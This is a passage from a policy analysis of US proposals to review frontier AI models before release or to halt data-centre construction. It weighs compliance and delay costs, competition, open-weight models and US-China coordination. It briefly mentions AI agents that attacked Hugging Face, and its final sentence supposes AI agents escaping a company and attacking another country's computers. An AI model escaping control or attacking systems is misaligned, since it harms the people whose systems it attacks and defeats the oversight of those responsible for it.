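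Even a long delay would only postpone the dangers of AI unless governments used the time to build a release review or researchers used it to find reliable tests for misalignment. A halt in construction would not itself lead officials to examine any model, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on chips that OpenAI already had.

### Leverage over companies and Congress

Some supporters care more about what AI companies would accept to end the delay than about the delay itself. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips Robins et al.) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5 per cent of its value. If the cost rises in proportion to size, a year's delay would cost a site like Massena's about $3.2 billion. A company facing such losses might well accept a safety review.

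A company might also spend the money on lobbying for repeal. Lobbying becomes more attractive as the list of conditions grows, and the federal bill's list includes sharing the companies' wealth. The pressure is also uneven, because a developer with plenty of data centres loses less than one that has just begun to build, and may even gain if its competitors can't catch up.

Pallone's approach avoids some of these drawbacks because he only threatens a halt. His threat is weak while a veto is likely, but it may matter more in negotiations over a smaller bill that the president might sign.

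A narrower law could put the pressure on individual companies by letting each developer build once it had registered its chips, met a security standard and agreed to outside testing of its models. A company could then end its own halt without waiting for Congress to pass laws on jobs and wealth. This would come close to a licence for data centres, and it would not address the concerns of people who object to the construction itself.

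### Building somewhere else

The most common objection is that developers would build elsewhere. This is true of local halts within the United States, as the Memphis project showed. Phillips Robins et al. find that how quickly a data centre gets power affects its returns more than energy costs or tax incentives do, so even a short pause could persuade a developer to choose another state. A national halt would stop developers from moving between states, but would give them the same reason to build in another country.

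The bill's ban on chip exports would make it harder for developers to move abroad, since most advanced AI chips are American designs. Without the ban, an American developer could rent a new data centre in Canada or the Gulf and lose little more than the time needed to build it. But the ban would also lead foreign buyers to turn to Chinese chips where they could, and allies would have reason to resent being cut off suddenly. Supporters reply that by stopping construction first, the United States would show other governments it was serious, which could make an international agreement easier to reach. Opponents expect China to build faster instead. No country has halted AI data centre construction nationwide for safety reasons, so neither side can cite a precedent.

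## Estimating the cost to innovation

Critics say release review would slow innovation, which can mean four things. Developers would pay for tests and paperwork, and customers would get each model later. Some developers would drop products whose expected profit didn't justify the cost of approval. Others would hold back investment because they couldn't predict what would pass, even if reviewers later approved everything.

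A government can shorten the delay by hiring more testers, but that does not help a developer who doesn't know what standard to meet.

### Paperwork and testing

Both supporters and opponents of frontier AI rules have produced low estimates of compliance costs. The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter European rules, estimated the cost of complying with a demanding draft of the EU law in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, it estimated €644,000 for five extra staff to run internal tests for just over five months, €410,000 for outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total of €1.4 million was 0.07 per cent of the almost €2 billion needed to build the model.

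That percentage is too low, because most of the €2 billion pays for chips and other hardware that the developer can reuse. If the developer spread the hardware cost over ten similar models, compliance would be about 0.6 per cent of each model's cost.

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) opposes the RAISE Act, but its estimate of the compliance work is modest. Rinehart asked several language models how much work the bill would create for a frontier developer. They estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The estimates vary widely, and New York has since weakened the law.

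The Commerce Department expected the federal reports proposed in 2024 to take 5,000 hours of work a year across as many as 15 companies. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that trade groups called this estimate far too low. Rinehart adds that official estimates of paperwork are often too low or too high. Government auditors found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

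None of these estimates covers an approval requirement, which might also include a safety case, a security audit and experiments with people. Medical devices offer a rough comparison. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) cites an average cost of $75 million to take a high-risk device through the approval process, including clinical trials. The table compares these figures with frontier developers' spending, as estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) and *The finances of AI* (Epoch AI). It assumes compliance work costs $200 an hour.

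| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Federal reports proposed in 2024, per company per year | $67,000, if 15 companies share the work |
| RAISE Act before its amendments, first year | Up to $562,000 |
| Draft EU rules, one model of 10^26 FLOP | €1.4 million |
| Approval of one high-risk medical device | $75 million |
| OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 | About $500 million |
| All of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 | About $5 billion |
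| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion |

If approving a frontier model cost as much as approving a high-risk device, one approval would equal 15 per cent of OpenAI's spending on final training runs in 2024, but only 1.5 per cent of its spending on research computing. The second percentage is a better guide, because a developer has to pay for many experiments before it can train a model worth releasing. Developers already run many of the tests, so a law would add less than the full cost.

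*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests that rules could take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. This would reduce paperwork, but by the time models can write good safety cases, they may already be capable enough to need them.

### Delay

Delay can cost a successful developer far more than paperwork. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Suppose a new model would increase that revenue by 10 per cent:

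$17 billion / 92 days = about $185 million a day

$185 million × 10% × 30 days = about $0.55 billion

$185 million × 10% × 90 days = about $1.7 billion

The 10 per cent is only an assumption, and the result is proportional to it:

| Revenue the model adds | 14-day wait | 30-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.13 billion | $0.28 billion | $0.83 billion |
| 10% | $0.26 billion | $0.55 billion | $1.7 billion |
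| 30% | $0.78 billion | $1.7 billion | $5.0 billion |

Some of the revenue in these figures would be delayed rather than lost. A customer with one large job for the new model may do it a month later, whereas a new monthly subscriber would pay for one month fewer. Revenue is also higher than profit, because the company has to pay for the computing power that serves its customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic made an operating loss in the same quarter. Some of the extra revenue would also have been taken from competitors, so their gain from the delay would offset part of Anthropic's loss.

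Customers also lose when a model's release is delayed. Most value the model at more than its price, or they wouldn't buy it, and some have planned around the release date. After the government's request delayed GPT-5.6 by about two weeks, TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) advised companies to specify in their contracts who would bear the cost of such a delay.

Testing is cheap compared with delay. A 4,300-hour review costs just under $1 million at the staff costs estimated earlier for a federal office. Each day of delay to the model in the example defers $18.5 million in revenue, enough to pay for about 19 such reviews. Tripling the testing team to finish in 30 days instead of 90 would reduce the company's deferred revenue by $1.1 billion. This would be worthwhile even if the extra testers were paid to sit idle for much of the year.

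### Products that nobody attempts

Nobody can count the products that companies never tried to make, so economists compare how many new products appear before and after a change in the law. The best-known example is the American drug law of 1962. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe. The new law also made them prove that it worked, and it removed the 180-day limit on the regulator's decision.

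Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted drugs based on chemicals never before sold in the United States. Companies launched an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To separate the law's effect from other causes, he built a statistical model of the earlier launches, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. It predicted about 41 launches a year after 1962 if the law had not changed. Peltzman compared the benefits patients lost with the money they saved by not buying useless drugs, and estimated the net loss as equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

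The size of this effect is uncertain, though both estimates below are large. Launches had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model attributes that fall to changes in the market and predicts a recovery, so his result depends on a forecast from only 15 years of data. The model implies that the law reduced launches by 66 per cent, whereas American launches fell by 54 per cent relative to British ones between 1960–61 and 1966–71. Peltzman replied that the British comparison understates the effect, because British companies also sold in America and the law deterred some of their drugs too.

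The benefits are also uncertain. Peltzman left drug safety out of the article, but he checked which drugs the American Medical Association considered ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative. By his deliberately pessimistic count, these made up 20 per cent of the new drugs from 1960–62 that it had assessed, and about 10 per cent of those from 1964–70. The law may therefore have kept out some poor drugs, although the numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

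A policy that reduces innovation can still benefit consumers. *Peltzman Revisited* concludes that easier approval of generic drugs discourages innovation, but that consumers gain more from the added competition than they lose.

Drug law before 1962 may be the better comparison for AI. The regulator could already refuse an unsafe drug and had to decide within 180 days, and more than 40 new drugs were still introduced each year. Peltzman measured the cost of adding proof of effectiveness and removing the deadline, but few supporters of release review want developers to prove that their models are useful.

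The drug figures also don't apply directly to AI models, because a drug can sell for decades, while developers replace frontier models within months. If a model would have been its company's best for six months, a 30-day review takes up a sixth of that time and a 90-day review takes up half. The loss is smaller if review delays the next model by the same amount, because the first model is then still the company's best for six months. A rejected model is also less of a waste than a rejected drug, since the developer can repair it or use what it learned to build the next one.

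Rogers studied the effect of easier approval by comparing types of medical device that the US regulator moved into a less strict category with similar types that stayed where they were. When devices moved from the strictest category to the middle one, most no longer needed clinical trials, and patent filings and applications to the regulator roughly tripled. When devices moved from the middle category to the least strict, patent filings rose by 40 per cent, and procedures that used the devices became 25 per cent cheaper.

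Rogers found no significant rise in serious injuries or deaths after either change, and reports of harm fell for devices that moved to the lightest category. A likely reason is that approval had protected manufacturers from many lawsuits, and they took more care when they lost that protection. This supports keeping AI developers open to lawsuits after their models pass a review.

Rogers's study is weak evidence against reviewing frontier models, because the regulator relaxed its rules only for established devices with a record of use. Rogers thinks the case for testing before sale is strongest for risky, groundbreaking products. An AI regulator could likewise thoroughly review the first model to reach a new level of capability, then ease the requirements for later models that are no more capable.

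The evidence from privacy law concerns much cheaper products. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and restricted how companies could use personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47 per cent. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so the apps that were never released included some that would have. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimate that app users would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

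Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) object that the study has no control group and probably overstates how many apps left because of the law. Janßen and colleagues accept that unaffected apps are hard to find, because the law applies to any company in the world that handles the data of people in the EU. They also surveyed 650 German app developers, of whom one in seven had removed an app because of the law and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. These shares are much smaller than the fall in the app store, though the survey missed developers who had gone out of business.

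A company that has spent $500 million on a model is unlikely to abandon it to save a few million dollars in compliance costs. But someone with $100,000 to fine-tune a model for farmers or translators might well give up, as the app developers did. The GDPR evidence is therefore mainly a warning against applying a rule meant for frontier models to small ones. The GDPR also reduced many developers' advertising revenue, which a release review would not do, so the evidence combines that effect with the effect of higher costs.

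### Uncertainty about what will pass

A company may hesitate to invest if it doesn't know what a regulator will demand, even when the demands turn out to be light. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* calls this one of the clearest findings in research on regulation. Waiting can be rational when a company cannot get its money back, as with a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

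Suppose a developer expects a 30-day review but sees a 10 per cent chance that it will take 180 days. The expected wait is:

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 180 = 45 days

In the Anthropic example, the small chance of a long review raises expected deferred revenue from $0.55 billion to about $0.83 billion, even though nine reviews in ten finish in 30 days.

Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) examined three decades of American approvals of high-risk medical devices and found that the first device of a new type spent 34 per cent longer in review than the next one, or about 28 months instead of 21. According to Fierce Biotech's *Study*, Stern put the cost of the extra 7.2 months at $6.7 million, on top of the average $94 million cost of bringing such a device to market.

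Stern found that the delay had little to do with the novelty of the technology and much more to do with unclear procedures. In an earlier version of the paper, she linked clearer application requirements to a fall of about 40 per cent in later entrants' approval times. Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation* reports her suggestion that regulators publish guidance sooner.

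A frontier developer is almost always in the position of the first entrant, because each new model may have abilities that no reviewer has tested. Making a 30-day review 34 per cent longer would add ten days and defer another $190 million in the example. Novelty may also matter more for AI than it did for devices, since reviewers have to search for abilities that even the developer doesn't know about. But published procedures would still help, and the American framework has none.

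### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule compares these costs with the harm that a review prevents. The review is worthwhile if:

reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm > cost of the review

Suppose customers value the extra service from the new model at twice what they pay for it. A 30-day wait then costs the company and its customers about $1.1 billion together, and a 90-day wait costs about $3.3 billion. This leaves out the computing costs that the company saves in the meantime. The review would have to reduce the probability of harm by at least:

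| Size of the harm | 30-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| $100 billion | 1.1 percentage points | 3.3 percentage points |
| $10 trillion, roughly a pandemic like COVID-19 | 0.011 points, or 1 in 9,000 | 0.033 points, or 1 in 3,000 |

The $1 billion trigger in Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act may be reasonable when officials have evidence against a particular model, but preventing a loss of that size would not justify delaying every successful model by a month.

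Whether a review could achieve the reductions in the table depends on numbers that nobody has measured. In the earlier example of reviewers' errors, 20 out of 1,000 models were dangerous and reviewers caught 16 of them. Suppose that 1 in 100 dangerous models would actually cause a $10 trillion disaster if released. The review then reduces the probability of disaster by 0.016 percentage points per model:

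0.016 × 0.01 × $10 trillion = $1.6 billion

This justifies the 30-day review but not the 90-day one. If 1 dangerous model in 20 would cause the disaster, the benefit is $8 billion and either review is worthwhile. If only 1 in 1,000 would, the benefit is $160 million and neither is worthwhile. A reasonable person could believe any of these estimates, and no test result from 2026 would prove them wrong.

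A longer review should be judged by what the extra time adds. With odds of 1 in 100, the four dangerous models that the 30-day review misses create an expected loss of $0.4 billion per model reviewed. Another 60 days would cost $2.2 billion, so extending the review would not be worthwhile even if testers then caught every dangerous model. The extra time makes sense only if the risk is higher, the first 30 days catch far fewer dangerous models, or the delay costs less than it would for one of Anthropic's most successful models.

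Delay can also cause the kind of harm that the review is meant to prevent. If hospitals and banks would have used the new model to avoid $20 million a day in losses from hacking, a 30-day wait would add $0.6 billion to the cost. Early access for trusted partners avoids part of that loss. Customers who can't get the new model may also switch to one that nobody has reviewed, such as an open-weight model from abroad. Speed can be extremely valuable in an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited* credits the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 with unprecedented net benefits, and delaying a model that helped researchers develop a vaccine would do as much harm as delaying the vaccine's approval.

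The rule works badly for the largest dangers. It treats a 1 in 9,000 chance of losing $10 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $1.1 billion, although many people would pay extra to avoid the disaster, as they do when they buy insurance. If the possible harm includes human extinction, the rule justifies almost any delay that reduces the risk even slightly, and the decision then depends entirely on a probability that experts can only guess.

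### Gaining trust and saving time

Supporters of approval reply that it can also increase sales. A hospital that doesn't trust a developer's own safety claims might buy a model that an independent regulator has approved. Peltzman acknowledged this possibility for drugs. A private tester would struggle to sell its findings to patients, who could get them from one another for free, and patients would distrust findings that the drug company had paid for. A public regulator avoids both problems. The added trust could in principle be worth more to companies than the cost of approval, but new drug launches still fell after 1962.

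In the Anthropic example, suppose a successor replaces the model six months after its planned release date, even if a review delays the release. A 30-day review would then leave five months of sales. To make up the lost revenue, approval would have to increase demand enough to raise the model's contribution from 10 to about 12 per cent of the company's revenue. A 90-day review would leave only three months, so the contribution would have to double to about 20 per cent. A modest gain in trust might therefore make up the revenue lost to a short review, but is unlikely to do so for a long one.

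Regulators can also save time without lowering their standards. The US drug regulator gives promising treatments for serious diseases a "breakthrough" designation, and its staff then advise the company closely during development. *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2026) found that the programme shortened clinical development by 23 per cent and did not affect the drugs' later safety. The programme helped less experienced companies the most.

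The time saved came from the company's own trials, so the equivalent for AI would be to involve reviewers while the developer is still testing. The reviewers could agree on the tests in advance and examine early versions of the model, then use the official review period to check the final version. Each day saved would be worth $18.5 million in revenue to the company in the example. But reviewers who helped plan the tests may be slow to find fault with them, so someone who took no part in the planning should make the final decision.

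## Weighing the effects on competition between firms and countries

A safety review that costs every developer the same amount can still favour large companies, because they can easily afford a cost that would ruin a small one. A delay that applies only in the United States could also help developers in China compete.

### How regulation can protect large companies

Regulatory capture is economists' term for a regulator serving the industry it is supposed to control. Stigler (1971) argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A few companies each gain a great deal from a favourable rule and lobby hard for it, while millions of customers each lose too little to fight it. The companies can then use the state to keep out newcomers, hold back substitutes for their products or fix prices.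 One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

An approval requirement could keep out newcomers, even if nobody intended it to, because much of the cost is fixed. Suppose one developer earns $600 million a year and another earns $68 billion, four times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If approving a model costs $2 million, the smaller company pays 0.3 per cent of its revenue, which is unlikely to drive it out of business. If approval costs $75 million, as it does for a high-risk medical device, the smaller company pays 12.5 per cent and the larger one 0.1 per cent.

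Waiting for approval is also harder for a newcomer than for a large company, which can keep selling its previous model during the review. A start-up that spends $50 million a month and has nothing else to sell needs another $150 million from investors to get through a 90-day review.

Large developers also already know the reviewers. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing body signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers can give the testers versions of a model with fewer safeguards, and staff from across the government can take part and give feedback. If Congress later made such tests compulsory, these companies would already know what the testers look for, which a newcomer would have to learn during its first review.

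Companies that see the rules early can also influence them. The White House did not publish its August framework, so companies outside the briefings had to decide whether to join a scheme they had not read. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* called this a complicated choice. Smaller developers objected, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Publishing the procedure would remove most of the advantage of early access, with little downside.

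Review can also work against the leading company. The first developer whose model reaches a new level of hacking ability has to wait while reviewers work out how to test it, and later developers benefit from the finished tests. If the leader waits 30 days and reviewers approve a competitor's similar model immediately, the competitor catches up by a month.

### The accusation against Anthropic and OpenAI

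Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of using frightening stories to get rules that would suppress cheaper open models. It also notes that Anthropic called for a coordinated pause in June 2026, three days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. When Amodei and Altman both called for slower development in September, Sacks dared them to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt (quoted in Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

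Some critics who want regulation are also suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the leading company decide how fast every company develops AI.

Outsiders cannot check a company's motives, but they can compare its requests with what a company seeking protection would want. Such a company would probably ask for a single federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. In his November essay, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei instead wants states to be free to go further in most areas and developers to remain liable even if they comply with the law. In his June essay, he also asks for safeguards against political favouritism. OpenAI fits the accusation somewhat better because it wants a national standard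 to replace the state laws, although a small developer would also save money by following one law instead of several.

The two companies have not always worked together on this. Altman once called Anthropic's approach to policy "fear-based marketing", according to Fudan University. But a rule can protect large companies whatever their reasons for supporting it.

A voluntary slowdown raises a more direct problem, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging an illegal agreement to improve their models more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want triple damages and a court order against the agreement. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the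 companies' safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow waiver from competition law, and Altman had replied that OpenAI would not wait for one.

Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). A law that made every developer wait would largely avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying the government and would not need a deal with its competitors.

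### Small companies and the firms that build on frontier models

Supporters reply that high thresholds exempt small companies. Amodei cites the $500 million revenue threshold in the California and New York laws, but start-ups dispute that it spares them higher compliance costs, according to Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*.

Few start-ups can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, so most would not need a review today. Those that can will soon lose their exemption if they succeed. A company with $100 million in revenue that triples its sales every year passes $500 million in about 18 months. It then faces the same duties as Google and may decide that selling itself to a larger company is easier. A legislature could avoid this by phasing in the duties as revenue grows.

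The exemption also weakens the review. A developer that gives away a model's weights may earn very little, so a revenue threshold can exempt a highly capable model that nobody can withdraw once it is released.

Many more companies build products on someone else's frontier model. Most would never need a review of their own, but they would have to wait for the model they depend on. For example, a start-up that sells a coding assistant running on a Claude or GPT model would have to keep using the old model during a 30-day review. The model's developer may sell a coding assistant too, and its engineers could use the new model to improve it during the review. Limiting internal deployment during that period would reduce this head start.

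Blocking a model already in use would harm the companies that build on it more than delaying its release would. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, any company whose product relied on that model alone had to find a replacement immediately. A regulator could reduce the damage by letting existing customers keep limited access while it investigates, unless the danger comes from that access.

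### Developers that publish their weights

An open-weight model should pass a review only if it would be acceptable with no safeguards. Once every model near the frontier can find and exploit software flaws, no open-weight model among them would pass, and the approval requirement would amount to a ban on publishing such models.

There is good evidence for the danger. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that its successor, GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. A criminal could do the same on rented chips without a Z.ai account, so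 Z.ai could not stop them by closing one.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, already supports open models. Its report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava diseases on their phones without a signal. Models like these would fall far below any threshold in this debate, so they are an argument against a broad ban but not a narrow one.

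The case for larger open models is mainly about competition and independence. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AISI calls their potential for misuse persistent and irreversible, but also lists their benefits. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model and save money, and no supplier can change the model or switch it off. Mozilla found that in September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the leading closed one on a common index, at 60 per cent of the price. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, explain that cheap, capable open models could be disastrous for closed developers' profit margins. A ban would remove a substitute for those developers' product, one of the favours Stigler expected industries to seek, so they would gain from it even if they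 supported it purely for safety.

One compromise is to make the ban temporary. An open-weight model adds less danger if closed models have had the same abilities for six months, because software companies have had that time to find and repair flaws in their software. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind the best closed models when Amazon published it in December 2026, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). A regulator could reasonably approve a model like Ergo if it posed only a hacking danger, but six months would not be enough to prepare for a new biological weapon.

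The American framework reportedly exempts open weights. If review became compulsory, this exemption would create the opposite problem, because a developer that expected its model to fail could avoid review by publishing the weights.

### Early access and scarce computing power

Early access for trusted partners helps protect the public but also gives them a commercial advantage over other firms. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Apple, and later to about 150, according to Fudan University. A partner that sells security software can repair its own product during the preview and then advertise it as safer than a competitor's. It can also learn to use the model in the rest of its business before competitors have access to it.

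The government could publish its criteria for choosing partners and limit them to defensive work until general release. It could also include smaller competitors in each industry. Adding companies would increase the risk of a leak, so the preview probably could not include every company that wanted to join.

Construction limits favour companies that already own data centres. Suppose a start-up rents 32,000 H100s for 90 days, enough for the 10^26 FLOP training run in the earlier example:

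32,000 × 90 × 24 = about 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, the run costs $138 million. If a halt in construction pushes the price up to $3, the cost rises to $207 million. A company that trains on its own chips doesn't pay the increase, but it gives up the chance to rent them out at the higher price. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could gain twice, because they train models and rent chips to other developers. A halt could therefore entrench large companies more than a release review would, although the halt's sponsors want to restrain them.

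### The American lead over China

Opponents of a slowdown say that it would let Chinese developers catch up. Judging this claim requires knowing how far ahead American developers are. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on an index of several benchmarks and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

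American models have a larger lead in hacking. In October Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its hacking index, was six to seven months behind closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap has widened again.

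The next table shows how much of these leads would remain if a review delayed every American release but no Chinese ones. It uses 200 days for the lead in hacking.

| Delay to each American release | Remaining overall lead | Remaining lead in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 days | 200 days |
| 14 days | 79 days | 186 days |
| 30 days | 63 days | 170 days |
| 90 days | 3 days | 110 days |

A 30-day review would therefore use about a third of the overall lead, and a 90-day review nearly all of it. The delay would not build up from one model to the next as long as developers kept training during reviews, so with a 30-day review the tenth model would reach the public 30 days late, just like the first.

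These figures describe what the public can use. The developer still has the model during the review, and American agencies may have it too, so America's military and scientific lead shrinks much less than its commercial one. Any Chinese developer that trains on the outputs of American models would also have to wait for their release. The true size of the lead is uncertain because companies in both countries may have stronger unreleased models.

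Limits on internal use hurt competitiveness more because they slow the research itself. Forecasters expected a 60-day waiting period to cause a 126-day delay, which is longer than the current overall lead. Amodei accepts that the size of the lead limits his own plan. He wrote in September that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious danger to national security. He hopes to lengthen the lead by restricting China's supply of chips, and supports three bills to do so, including the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act.

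### Releases from abroad

An American regulator can order an American company to hold back a model, but it has no such power over a developer in Beijing. Once that developer publishes a model's weights, anyone in the United States can download them. If the regulator blocks a closed American model because of its hacking ability, an open Chinese model with similar ability may appear in six or seven months. The block would still give defenders that time to prepare.

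Supporters of review have a partial answer, which is to apply the rule to every model sold in the country, wherever it was trained. The EU's AI Act already works this way. Chinese companies would then also need approval to sell to American customers, so American developers would not be at a disadvantage in their own market. For open-weight models, the rule could apply to the companies that run them for others. Fireworks, one such company, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Reviewers could download and test these models without the Chinese developers' help, as AISI did with GLM-5.2.

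This would control most lawful business use, since few companies want to run a very large model on their own chips. It would not stop criminals, who can rent chips under a false name or in another country. American developers would still face unreviewed competitors in the rest of the world.

Chinese developers already need approval for most public chatbots, yet they have come within about three months of the frontier. This suggests that compulsory review need not ruin an industry. But the Chinese rules may not delay a company from posting model weights for foreigners to download.

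### When data centres would move abroad

A release review gives developers little reason to move their data centres. If the rule applies to models sold in the United States, a developer that trains its model in Canada needs the same approval. A rule that applies to the data centre itself, such as a construction halt or a licence for large clusters, does give developers a reason to move.

Whether they go depends on the length of the delay and the extra cost of building elsewhere. *The Compute Coalition* estimated that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million. Suppose an equivalent site abroad would open on time but cost $800 million more over its lifetime, because of dearer power and tighter security. Moving pays if the delay at home is longer than:

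$800 million / $500 million a year = 1.6 years, or about 19 months

On these figures, a year-long pause like New York's would not justify a developer moving abroad, but a national halt with no end date would. The developer would also need to find a country with spare electricity and get permission to export the chips, so the American government could still stop the move by refusing a licence.

If the data centres did leave, the United States would lose tax revenue and the right to inspect the sites. The host country could seize the chips in a dispute, and foreign spies might find it easier to reach the model weights. The United States could keep some control by making chip exports conditional on inspections and security standards, but only while buyers cannot get similar chips from China.

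### Terms for slowing down together

If American and Chinese developers slowed down by the same amount, neither side would lose ground to the other. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would join a pause only if several well-resourced developers in more than one country stopped under the same conditions and each could check that the others had stopped. Quartz quotes the company's warning that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", so a developer could cheat in secret and take the lead.

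The heads of the four leading American developers all endorsed a slower pace on 12 September, but they committed themselves to different things:

| Leader | What he supported | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slower progress, and outside evaluators inside his company straight away | Any slowdown by democracies must be shorter than their lead over China |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The same pace in principle, and similar evaluators | Welcomes a federal framework but says OpenAI need not wait for it |
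| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | Wrote "Dario is right" | None stated in that post |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction of Amodei's plan | The details "need working through" |

None of these statements specifies how much the company would slow down. Berkowitz wrote at the time that it was not yet clear whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant. He also noted that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

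ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. He thinks the easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He compares this to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles and left each side with a deterrent.

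The comparison is imperfect because those treaties left the two sides roughly equal, whereas an equal limit on the speed of AI development today would preserve an American lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, and Amodei wants to keep the chip controls during any slowdown. China might reasonably see a slowdown on these terms as a proposal that it stay behind. It could still accept if its leaders came to fear losing control of AI more than they fear American dominance, or if the United States offered something in return, such as access to some chips.

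Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a broader process, in which the United Nations would work on verification before the next major advance in AI and the countries most exposed to biological and cyber dangers would help set the testing standards. This might give China more reason to trust the result, but a larger group would probably take longer to agree. Fudan University warns that AI could go through several generations while governments negotiate a pause.

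The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in his November essay. After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). A hotline would require less of either country than even the easiest agreement on Amodei's list. It could still help if a group of AI agents escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other, because officials could quickly say that the attack was an accident.
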